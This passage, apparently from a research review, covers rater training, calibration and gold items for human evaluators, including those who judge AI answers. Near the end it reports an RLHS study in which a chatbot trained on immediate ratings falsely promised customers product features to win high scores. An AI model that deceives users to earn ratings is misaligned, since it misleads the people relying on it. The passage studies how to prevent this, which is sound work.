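An older method, rater-error training, warns people about common scoring faults. These include scoring too generously (leniency), giving everyone middling scores, and letting a general impression of someone influence every separate score (the halo effect). Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, reports that such warnings reduced leniency and halo but also made ratings less accurate. This can happen because scores that look like errors are sometimes correct. If a manager deserves 6 out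 of 7 on three dimensions, a rater who gives 6, 6 and 6 is right, but may change the scores to 7, 6 and 4 after hearing that similar scores are a bad sign.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy, and people who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. A warning that long answers are often overrated could have the same weakness, since it doesn't help an evaluator decide what rating a particular long answer deserves.

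### Large gains in workplace experiments

Woehr and Huffcutt compared four kinds of training in their 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*. Gorman reports that they found an average effect size of 0.83 for frame-of-reference training, which would make the average trained person more accurate than about 80% of untrained people. This is much larger than the 0.37 for refutation texts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the frame-of-reference studies compared the training with a control session or with nothing, while the comparison groups for refutation texts had another lesson on the same facts.

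*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that the training works. The size of the gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy, one of the measures that improved most, is based on whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores from one person to the next. A rater who gives everybody two points too many can still get a perfect score on it. If training has the same effect on people who evaluate AI, it might help them choose the better of two answers more than it helps them decide whether one answer is good enough.

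These averages don't show how long the gain lasts. Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, tested people immediately after training and again after two weeks in which they did not use it. The trained group's ratings were still closer to the experts' than the control group's. Two weeks is short compared with most annotation projects, although evaluators who use a standard every day might remember it better.

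### Smaller gains in clinics

Training for medical examiners has historically brought only limited benefits, according to *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). One trial it cites, by Cook and colleagues (2009), tested a workshop for doctors who observe and score trainees' consultations with patients. The workshop combined frame-of-reference training with error training and practice in observing behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 31 doctors to take it immediately or later, and all of them scored videos at the start and again four weeks afterwards.

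The team measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores due to real differences between trainees rather than to the raters. It rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the workshop group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group still waiting, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy did not improve either. Yet average confidence rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale in an analysis that included another 21 doctors who took the workshop.

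With only 31 doctors, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and an early gain might have faded within four weeks. The error training may also have cancelled some of the benefit, as it did in Pulakos's experiment. But the doctors felt more confident without scoring any better, which counts against the course, and a developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would not notice the problem.

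Newer trials have had more mixed results. In *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 94 doctors, of whom 77 finished, to a control group or to about six hours of training spread over three months. After training, doctors correctly judged how much supervision a trainee needed in 58% of cases, compared with 50% in the control group. They made more accurate written observations (an average of 6.1 against 4.3), but also more inaccurate ones (3.5 against 2.4). Just under two-thirds of the observations were accurate in both groups, so the trained doctors wrote more but each observation was no more likely to be accurate. The team also reported that inappropriate strictness offset some of the benefit.

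Yeates and colleagues tried a shorter session, closer in time and content to the scoring task. They randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 UK medical schools to two groups. One group spent about 35 minutes scoring and discussing two videos of students talking with a patient about asthma treatment, and was given an expert panel's scores and reasons. Both groups then scored two other videos of the same task. The session did not make examiners' scores more alike overall, but it affected which students they failed.

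| Student's performance | Failed by control group | Failed by trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fail, according to the panel | 21% | 37% |
| Good, according to the panel | 6% | 11% |

Yeates and colleagues count the first row as a benefit because training roughly doubled the odds that an examiner would agree with the panel about the weaker student. The second difference could be due to chance. Together, however, the figures suggest that training made examiners stricter more than it improved their judgement. In signal detection terms, discrimination barely changed (d' went from 0.77 to 0.86), while the threshold for failing a student fell from about 1.2 to 0.8. These are rough estimates from only two videos.

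The team also found that examiners whose first scores had been far from the average moved closer to it on the narrow fail. But it seems to have used different videos to identify these examiners in the two groups. The control group's first video was also used to measure the effect, which alone could make that group look more erratic.

### Who benefits, and for how long

Among 36 Japanese physical therapists, training helped mainly those who began with low accuracy. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, gave half of them two 90-minute online sessions, while the others studied the scoring chart alone. They measured accuracy with weighted kappa, which is 1 when a therapist's scores match the correct ones perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

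| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy at first, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Low accuracy at first, control | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| High accuracy at first, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| High accuracy at first, control | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The less accurate therapists kept most of their gain for a month. But the trained group had rewatched two of the last test's three videos during the course and discussed them with a trainer. Some of these therapists may have remembered the right scores for those videos without being able to apply the standard to a new one.

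Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of training for simulated clinical exams, including this one, and found no consistent pattern in how long effects lasted. Tests after four days and after two months showed no improvement, while two studies with tests at one month showed lasting gains. But one of those two retested nine raters at the end of a month-long course, so it can't show whether the gains lasted a month after the course. None of the studies examined refresher training, although many institutions require it. Several found that trained examiners marked more harshly.

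The workplace experiments may look better partly because of who took part. Most of the 471 undergraduates in four of them had never rated anyone's performance, so they had no established standard to give up. The researchers had also chosen videos that showed good and bad behaviour clearly. Experienced clinicians have their own ideas of competence, and Thampy and colleagues note that training may influence them less when it conflicts with those ideas. A course that worked on new evaluators therefore may not work as well on doctors or lawyers rating answers in their own field.

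### How examiners' standards drift

Language examinations provide much longer records, because many examiners return year after year. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) tracked examiners who marked a national English writing paper from 2002 to 2014. Individual examiners' severity and consistency changed over time, so one year's marking was a poor guide to the next year's, especially when the group's membership changed.

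*Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* covers 104 raters and almost 60,000 examinees in a Finnish speaking test between 2009 and 2019, and reports that raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner, and whether training took place on site or remotely, could also influence how raters scored. The data come from working examinations rather than randomised experiments, so other changes during the decade may explain part of the pattern.

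This gradual drift in standards after training is hard to notice from inside the group. If one examiner becomes lenient, comparing scores with colleagues will reveal it, but if everyone becomes lenient together, they will still agree, and someone has to re-mark old scripts to find out. The same could happen to evaluators who test successive versions of an AI system. The system would seem to improve each month even if its answers stayed the same. The developer could detect this by regularly mixing in some old answers, for example as gold items.

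The effect of training on severity and consistency in these examinations is less clear. Raczynski (2014) points out in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* that far less research exists on rater training for large writing tests than for workplaces. Bonk and Ockey (2003) found that experienced raters who returned tended to become more severe and much more consistent, while new raters were less consistent. But experience and selection could explain this as easily as training could.

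Individual feedback has some experimental support. In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen randomly assigned 93 first-time raters to receive feedback on their scoring once, twice or not at all. They report that the feedback significantly reduced rater effects, patterns such as scoring everyone too harshly. However, telling an examiner "you are half a point harsher than the others" is useful only if the others are right.

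### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Training can make raters agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose three evaluators score two AI answers for accuracy out of 10. One is short and correct and deserves a 9. The other is long and wrong and deserves a 3. The evaluators then compare their scores in a calibration session led by a trainer who believes that longer answers are more accurate. If they adopt the trainer's belief, they may agree more closely on scores that are wrong.

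| Evaluator | Short, correct answer: before → after | Long, wrong answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 → 5 | 3 → 8 |
| B | 7 → 5 | 5 → 8 |
| C | 5 → 6 | 7 → 7 |

The evaluators' scores for each answer differed by up to 4 points before the session and by only 1 afterwards. But their average distance from the right score more than doubled, from 2 points to just over 4. Two of the three had preferred the correct answer, but after the session all three preferred the wrong one. A developer who looked only at agreement would call the session a success and train the reward model on the resulting scores.

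*Rater training*, published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, reports an experiment on the components of frame-of-reference training. Teaching people the standard increased their agreement but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice in rating did make people more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. Some of the benefit attributed to instruction in earlier studies with weaker control groups may therefore have come from practice.

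### Where the right scores come from

Feedback can improve accuracy only if somebody knows the right score, and most of this research uses experts' scores as the right ones. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017) quote Woehr and Huffcutt's conclusion that people trained on experts' standards will produce ratings more like the experts', but this does not show whether the experts are right.

Who serves as an expert varies a good deal. Several workplace experiments used a pair of videos for which three graduate students with about three years' experience had rated each performance and then agreed on its "true" scores. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* describes a workshop on a form for rating doctors' teaching, after which the intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64. The form's three developers had supplied the expert scores.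 Using their scores as the standard makes sense if the aim is to have everyone use the form as its developers intended, which is close to Coyne's idea of extension. The higher correlation would be weak evidence that the scores identify good teachers.

Even a large and careful panel may not establish the correct score. Yeates and colleagues recruited 11 senior examiners from nine medical schools, who scored the asthma videos, discussed their reasons and then adjusted their scores. For the student who narrowly failed, the panel's scores ranged from 10 to 21 on a scale from 6 to 27 and averaged 15. The 171 examiners in the trial gave the same student an average of 18, and 71% of them passed the student. The researchers accept that people could debate whether the panel was right.

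Some researchers doubt that a single right score always exists. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the view that examiners' differences are error from the view that they are legitimate differences of expert opinion. Which view is right depends on the question. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about how much warmth a consultation needs, but not about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

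The experts can all be wrong about a factual question, and a larger panel won't help if most experts share the false belief. Frame-of-reference training would then teach trainees the misconception. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because trainees' scores would move closer to the experts' and to each other's, and a test a month later might show that they had retained the lesson.

To avoid this, a trainer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, such as clinical studies for a claim about a vaccine or court records for a claim about a case. Trainees who disagree can also help. Thampy and colleagues report that some examiners in Edwards's study dismissed the experts' score, particularly when the reasons for it were unconvincing. The trainer should check such an objection before recording it as an error, because an evaluator who rejects the reference score may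 be the only person present who knows that the court case is real.

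## How to onboard and calibrate people who judge AI behaviour

Researchers have tested training far more on managers, doctors and examiners than on people who judge AI systems. Apart from the driving-game experiments, the closest tests concern one narrow skill, telling AI-written text from human writing. This skill differs from rating an answer's quality, but false beliefs about AI can distort both.

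### Brief lessons and long experience

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Those who saw text from GPT-3, then one of the most capable models, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Many underestimated the model. Some thought AI made grammatical mistakes, and one thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate's wish to be home with his wife and son.

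The team then gave another 1,170 workers one of three short lessons before the same task.

| Lesson | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | 49% |
| Three practice texts with explained answers | 55% | 65% |
| Three practice pairs with explained answers | 53% | 53% |

Only the lesson with practice texts clearly improved overall accuracy, and it raised confidence much more than accuracy. Based on the published figures, workers who had this lesson appear to have recognised 50% of the machine's texts instead of 36%, but also to have wrongly attributed 39% of the human texts to the machine instead of 35%. So they became slightly better at telling the two apart, and more inclined to label any text as machine-written. The written advice warned that grammar and style could mislead, but none of the lessons focused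 on refuting the belief that machines write badly, which Clark and colleagues suggest as a remedy. Each worker judged only five texts, straight after the lesson.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found far better judges of AI-written text without training anyone. Five people who often used AI for writing read 300 articles, half of them written by AI, and their majority verdict on who wrote each article was wrong only once. Four people who didn't use AI for writing did little better than chance on a batch of 60 articles, although they felt confident.

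The five experts are a small, selected group. The team recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had done almost perfectly, and people who edit text for a living may notice more about prose than others do. Their skill didn't always carry over to new models. One expert recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had told it to write more like a human.

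A single session of training can improve people's ability to recognise AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by AI. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after each pair or only at the end. People who got immediate feedback were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the others, and their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. They also relied less on the idea that the more readable text must be the human one. Without immediate feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident.

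In the Czech experiment, how often people worked with AI did not predict their accuracy. This seems to conflict with the American result, but the Czech question covered all work with AI, not only writing. Experience may help mainly when people find out whether they were right. Someone who edits AI text every day sees many examples they know came from AI. An evaluator who has rated 10,000 medical answers may never have learned which ones were wrong, so experience alone is a poor reason to exempt anyone from training. The Czech team did not retest anyone later, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

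### What developers do now

Developers publish little about how they prepare evaluators. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how Meta screened annotators for its Llama 2 model by testing their reading and writing, their understanding of the guidelines, and how well their judgements matched Meta's approach to quality and sensitive topics. It is unclear whether the people who compared answers took these tests, and Meta does not say in its later papers.

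Some smaller projects give more detail. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, put every annotator through a calibration phase and kept only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators completed ten practice tasks, and each queue of work had to pass at least 85% of its attention tests before the main collection began. The team later asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices and removed people who repeatedly gave poor feedback. Trainees for *ORCA* (2026), a test of AI-written code, took an entrance quiz and a tutorial on common pitfalls, then had to explain their reasoning in a qualifying task. *MedMeta* (2026), which tests summaries of medical research, had annotators practise on examples that showed the correct score and the reasons for it.

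Evaluators may disagree because the guidelines are flawed. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report, recommends checking a draft of the guidelines for ambiguous definitions and missing cases, with help from an AI model, before any annotator sees it. A few annotators should then label the same cases independently, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines before full annotation starts.

*MENLO* (2025), a dataset of ratings in 47 language varieties, made revisions of this kind after a disappointing pilot, changing the questions, guidelines and rating software together. When annotators rated whether an answer's tone suited the local culture, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across five languages, although it fell in Italian. Because the changes were made together, the figures can't show which one helped. *MENLO* also tested annotators on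 practice tasks before giving them real ones.

Passing such a test doesn't show that the evaluator passed because of training or would still pass in two months. Some teams keep checking evaluators' work. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), researchers reviewed each annotator's work after every batch and had other people redo about 360 responses.

### Gold items and bonuses

A gold item is a task with a known answer that a developer mixes into ordinary work to check accuracy. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold item has a near-certain answer and looks like every other task. They paid 90 online annotators to choose the safer of two AI answers in each of nine tasks, and offered a bonus of half the basic fee for getting both gold items right. Half of the annotators got gold items that looked ordinary, while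 the rest got gold items that openly instructed them to pick a particular answer.

With the ordinary-looking items, annotators who got both right were 92% accurate on the other seven tasks, and those who missed at least one were 81% accurate. With the open instructions, the figures were 90% and 83%. The experiment was small, so the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. The results show that gold items help to identify accurate annotators. They don't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every annotator could earn it.

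Annotators who know the pass mark can save effort by aiming just above it, which makes additional gold items less useful in the team's mathematical model. If effort were fixed, the variance in who earns the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of gold items, n. When annotators adjust their effort, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 gold items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

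Bonuses encourage effort, but an evaluator who sincerely believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism can try hard and still reject the correct answer. For gold items, Liu, Cai and colleagues used the comparisons in which a reward model had the highest confidence. This is a reasonable way to check attention, but the reward model was trained on earlier evaluators' choices, so it could assign high confidence to an answer that only a shared misconception supports. To detect misconceptions, developers need gold items whose answers come from outside evidence.

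Showing people the same item twice has a similar weakness, because it can catch guessing but not a firm false belief. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest it as a cheaper alternative to expert checks. They calculate that on three of four datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of an annotator's choices to judge their quality reliably, because so many comparisons are close calls. Their model treats poor work as random guessing. If careful evaluators repeat their own choices 95% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the tasks will repeat theirs only 86% of the time, and a repeat check could catch them. A careful evaluator with a firm false belief will still repeat 95% of their choices, so the check won't distinguish them from other careful evaluators.

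### When experts disagree on principle

Some questions developers ask evaluators have no settled answer to use as a gold item. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and risk of harm. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences.

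The psychiatrists still agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30 across the eight qualities. Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the AI's limits. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In a later interview, the psychiatrist said an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts were applying different clinical principles, and doubt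 that more calibration would help.

The case is convincing for boundaries but weaker for the other qualities. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently. They also gave their reasons after scoring, and people may find a principle to fit choices they made for other reasons. Scores differed from the three experts' average by only about half a point, and even disagreement that modest would produce a low correlation if most of the answers were similar in quality.

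One piece of evidence for principled disagreement also depends on a scale that the paper describes inconsistently. The paper argues that the strictest psychiatrist was consistent because this person also gave the highest harm scores. But the methods section describes 5 as the best score on every scale. If so, the high scores would mean that this psychiatrist considered the answers less harmful than the others did.

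A calibration session could do real damage to the scores for boundaries. If the two psychiatrists compromised on a 3, they would appear to agree on a score that neither thought was right. A developer could instead split the question, as Coyne recommends. Any evaluator can check whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, so trainers can correct mistakes about that. The developer could openly decide the policy question of whether it *should* say so, or record each expert's view without trying to change it. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping that statement with their scores.

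Entry tests can also remove legitimate differences between annotators. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests AI models on everyday value dilemmas, admitted only annotators who agreed closely with expert labels (a kappa of at least 0.75) and had "no obvious value biases". Such a test makes sense if annotators only identify which values are at stake, but it would exclude people for having different values if they had to decide which value should take priority.

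### A programme for medical answers

The programme below combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately, and often on people who don't evaluate AI.

| Step | Best evidence | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which misconceptions trainees hold | Elmendorf and colleagues found that answers about housing supply were barely consistent from one survey to the next, so a single question isn't enough | US residents |
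| Refute those misconceptions | Danielson and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.37 | Mostly students |
| Practise on sound and flawed cases, with explained feedback | Milička and colleagues raised accuracy by 10 points with simple feedback, and Leder and colleagues improved judgements of both real and fake news with explained feedback | Readers of AI text, players of a misinformation game |
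| Test on new cases | Morewedge and colleagues found that the lesson with the better quiz scores reduced bias less | Adult volunteers |
| Retest after some weeks with hidden items | Sellier and colleagues found better decisions in a class exercise that students did not connect with their training | Business students |
| Schedule refreshers from measured decay | Maertens and colleagues restored fading effects with boosters | People learning to resist misinformation |
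| Keep an untrained comparison group | In the trial by Cook and colleagues, reliability rose at least as much among doctors still waiting for the workshop | Doctors |

Suppose a developer employs evaluators to compare answers to medical questions, and suspects that some evaluators think antibiotics cure colds. Antibiotics work against bacteria, not the viruses that cause colds. An evaluator with this misconception would penalise a correct answer for not recommending antibiotics.

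Before the course, the developer tests whether trainees believe that antibiotics help with colds. Trainees judge four pairs of answers about colds, two on one day and two several days later, mixed with pairs on other subjects. Only one answer in each pair about colds recommends antibiotics. A trainee who guesses has a one in 16 chance of choosing that answer every time, so someone who does so probably holds the belief. They might also have chosen those answers for their length, so the developer varies which answer is longer and asks for a one-sentence reason.

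*Refuting it.* Trainees who hold the belief then read a short text:

> Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so antibiotics don't help with a cold, although many people think they do. An answer that suggests rest and fluids for an ordinary cold has not left out a cure. Antibiotics do treat some illnesses that also cause a sore throat, such as strep throat, so whether the advice is good depends on which illness the answer is about.

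The last sentence is there to prevent overcorrection.

*Practising.* The practice cases include situations where antibiotics are the right treatment.

| Patient | Answer recommends antibiotics | Answer advises against antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Has an ordinary cold | Flawed | Sound |
| Has strep throat, confirmed by a test | Sound | Flawed |

Trainees commit to a judgement before they see the correct one. The feedback then shows them which detail decides the case, such as a positive test.

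*Testing on new cases.* The final test uses illnesses that the course didn't mention, such as viral bronchitis and bacterial kidney infections. The developer doesn't tell trainees that the test is about antibiotics. To reveal overcorrection, the developer reports accuracy separately for cases where antibiotics are right and cases where they are wrong.

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, could supply some of the test material. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 doctors wrote its 48,562 scoring criteria. Doctors also made 60,896 judgements of whether AI answers met a smaller set of shared criteria, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Each graded answer received only about two judgements, so the developer should still check every gold item against clinical evidence. Criteria on which doctors can reasonably differ, such as how much reassurance to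 give an anxious patient, should not be used as gold items.

*Retesting and refreshing.* Over the following weeks, the developer adds new, unlabelled pairs about antibiotics to ordinary work. Twenty pairs are too few to assess one person, since someone who scores 70% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 90%. They are more useful for comparing groups. Tests after one week and four weeks show how quickly the trained group's lead over the untrained group is shrinking, and the developer schedules a refresher before the lead falls below a preset minimum.

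Until the untrained group has taken the course, the developer should keep the group's ratings on the affected subjects out of any system that patients will use.

### A trial that would test durability

A trial using the same materials could provide much of the missing evidence on AI evaluators. It would recruit working evaluators who had chosen the answer favouring antibiotics for colds in all four opening pairs, and randomly assign them to four groups.

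| Group | Training at the start | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Refutation text and practice with feedback | Nothing |
| Course and refresher | The same course | Ten minutes recalling and explaining the correction |
| Guidelines | A text with the correct facts but no refutation or practice | Nothing |
| Comparison | Equally long training on an unrelated subject, such as privacy | Nothing |

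The guidelines group matters because most developers already give evaluators written instructions.

All four groups would take a test straight after training, then judge 20 hidden pairs after one week, four weeks (just before the refresher) and 12 weeks. Antibiotics would be the right treatment in half of the pairs and the wrong one in the other half, and the main outcome would be average accuracy across the two halves. The researchers would ask directly about colds only after the last hidden pairs, so that the question didn't remind anyone of the course. Pairs on unrelated medical subjects would show whether training had made people more careful in general.

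Raters who forget their training might leave before the final tests, which would make the training look more durable than it is. To prevent this, vendors would have to keep giving every rater work until the study ends, whatever their scores, or the researchers would have to pay those who left to come back for the tests. If colleagues discuss their work, the researchers should assign whole teams to each group instead of individuals, which would require more people.

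If individual scores have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, a trial would need 55 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Four groups would need 220 people in total. If 30% of evaluators hold the misconception, the researchers would have to screen more than 730 to find them, before allowing for dropout. Even then, a measured lead of 10 points at 12 weeks would have a 95% interval from 3 to 17, which would show that some of the effect had lasted but not how much. Narrowing the interval to between about 6 and 14 would take 220 people per group, so several developers might need to run the trial together.

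The researchers would measure the effect on the learned reward by fitting a separate reward model to each group's choices at each stage, using the same starting model and the same pairs. They would then test these models on answers about illnesses that no evaluator had judged. The logistic formula gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the comparison group chooses the correct answer about colds 40% of the time, while the course group chooses it 70% of the time at first and 55% after 12 weeks.

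| Choices used to fit the reward model | Correct answer chosen | Correct answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 40% | −0.41 |
| Course group, straight after training | 70% | 0.85 |
| Course group, 12 weeks later | 55% | 0.20 |

The course group would have kept half of its 30-point advantage in choices, and its reward model would still score the correct answer higher. But the margin would have shrunk by about three-quarters, so a modest bonus for length or confident wording could put the wrong answer ahead.

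These groups contain only people who began with the misconception, so the researchers should also fit reward models to a realistic mix of evaluators. If believers make up 30% of the workforce and everyone else chooses correctly 85% of the time, training the believers would raise the overall share of correct choices from 71.5% to 80.5%. The correct answer's lead in reward would grow from 0.92 to 1.42. In that case, the misconception would have weakened the training signal without reversing it, and the course might not be worth its cost.

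Finally, the researchers would train a small language model against each reward model and have doctors check each model's advice on colds and bacterial infections, without knowing which model gave it. Better ratings alone wouldn't prove that the course had improved the system, as the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed.

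## What to do about misconceptions that training leaves in place

In the hypothetical trial on antibiotics, evaluators who had taken the course still chose the wrong answer about colds 45% of the time after 12 weeks. A developer could teach them again, or leave the belief alone and limit the damage by estimating the belief and adjusting for it, delaying the rating until the consequences are visible, using other evaluators, or helping people with each judgement. The experiments on these methods did not compare them with a course, so any ranking is partly guesswork.

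### Allowing for the belief

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, inferred people's beliefs and preferences together from their ratings of a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot could either get wet or use an umbrella, and using the umbrella made it more likely to spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and another rated a plainer mobile robot. The humanoid was programmed to be less likely to spill, but people expected the opposite. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the mobile robot). When the method assumed that people knew the real risks, it wrongly inferred that they cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. When it estimated their beliefs as well, it correctly inferred that they cared more about the humanoid.

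Only 12 people remained in each group after checks on their responses. Gong and Zhang also acknowledge that different combinations of belief and preference can explain the same ratings. Researchers can separate the two if they already know what people want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players. They presumably want to win, so researchers can estimate their beliefs about where to serve. If evaluators are all trying to pick the accurate answer, researchers can likewise infer their beliefs from their consistent errors.

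Lang and Forré instead assume that the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator scores programs by adding up the value of everything they notice.

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator notices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code | Working code | 5 |
| B | Working code and a hidden security flaw | Working code | 5 |
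| C | Working code and an obvious security flaw | Both | −3 |

From A and B, a developer who knows that the evaluator missed the flaw can work out that working code is worth 5, but not what a flaw is worth, because neither score depends on it. With program C, the developer can calculate that a flaw is worth −3 − 5 = −8, so B deserved −3. But a developer who had only A and B, and thought the evaluator had noticed the flaw, would conclude that flaws do no harm.

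Lang and Forré show that the developer can use a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs instead of an exact one, as long as the broader model can represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal features of an AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test the idea.

An outdated estimate of an evaluator's belief could also do harm. Suppose an evaluator thinks a robot has a 50% chance of falling on a shortcut, when the real chance is 10%, and regards a fall as a loss of 20 points. They will judge the shortcut as if it carried an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. A developer who assumes the evaluator knows the real chance will infer that a fall is a loss of 10 / 0.1 = 100 points, and the robot will be far too cautious. A developer who knows about the belief will correctly infer 20. If a course then corrects the belief, the evaluator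 will judge the shortcut by an expected loss of only 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. A developer who still assumes a belief of 50% will infer that a fall is a loss of 2 / 0.5 = 4 points, and the robot will be reckless. Anyone combining this method with training therefore has to measure beliefs again after the course. The new estimate need not be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which small errors in predicting a person's behaviour caused only small errors in the learned reward.

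For some tasks, developers can avoid estimating people's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy point out that if two clips end in the same place, a person expects the same things to happen after both, so those expectations cancel out when they compare the clips. In simulations on a grid of 25 squares, it took about 15,000 choices to learn the rewards fairly accurately when the clips in each pair ended in different places, and fewer when they ended in the same place. But this method doesn't help with false beliefs about what the clip itself shows, and it has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, since two different answers rarely leave a user in the same position.

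Developers could instead give less weight to unreliable judgements. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the logistic formula to do this, and the resulting reward models placed more value on factual accuracy. However, if 60% of evaluators choose the wrong answer, halving the weight of every choice still leaves the wrong answer ahead. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each evaluator's reliability and the true preference together, but if most evaluators share a misconception, this method might treat the well-informed minority as unreliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reverses the choices of people who consistently disagree with the others, but warns that this could override legitimate minority views.

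Modelling evaluators' beliefs may be unnecessary on purely factual questions. To account for an evaluator's belief that antibiotics cure colds, a developer has to know that they don't, and could then just correct the affected ratings. Modelling beliefs is more useful when the developer knows the facts from another source and wants to learn the evaluator's values, such as how to weigh a faster cure against side effects.

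### Waiting for the consequences

Some false beliefs disappear once the evaluator sees what an answer leads to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot whose customers couldn't see the products' features. A customer who needs an 8K television may rate the chatbot highly for falsely promising one. Their method, hindsight simulation, delays the rating until an AI model has simulated what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement.

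The team trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of them. Each person rated their chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
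| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was better.

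People tested the finished chatbots, but an AI model playing the customer had supplied all the training feedback. The team compared this model's choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they matched every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. In tests with simulated customers, using a weaker simulator lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, while training on immediate ratings resulted in a true utility of −0.71. A simulator that doesn't see the conversation can still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by raising the customer's hopes.

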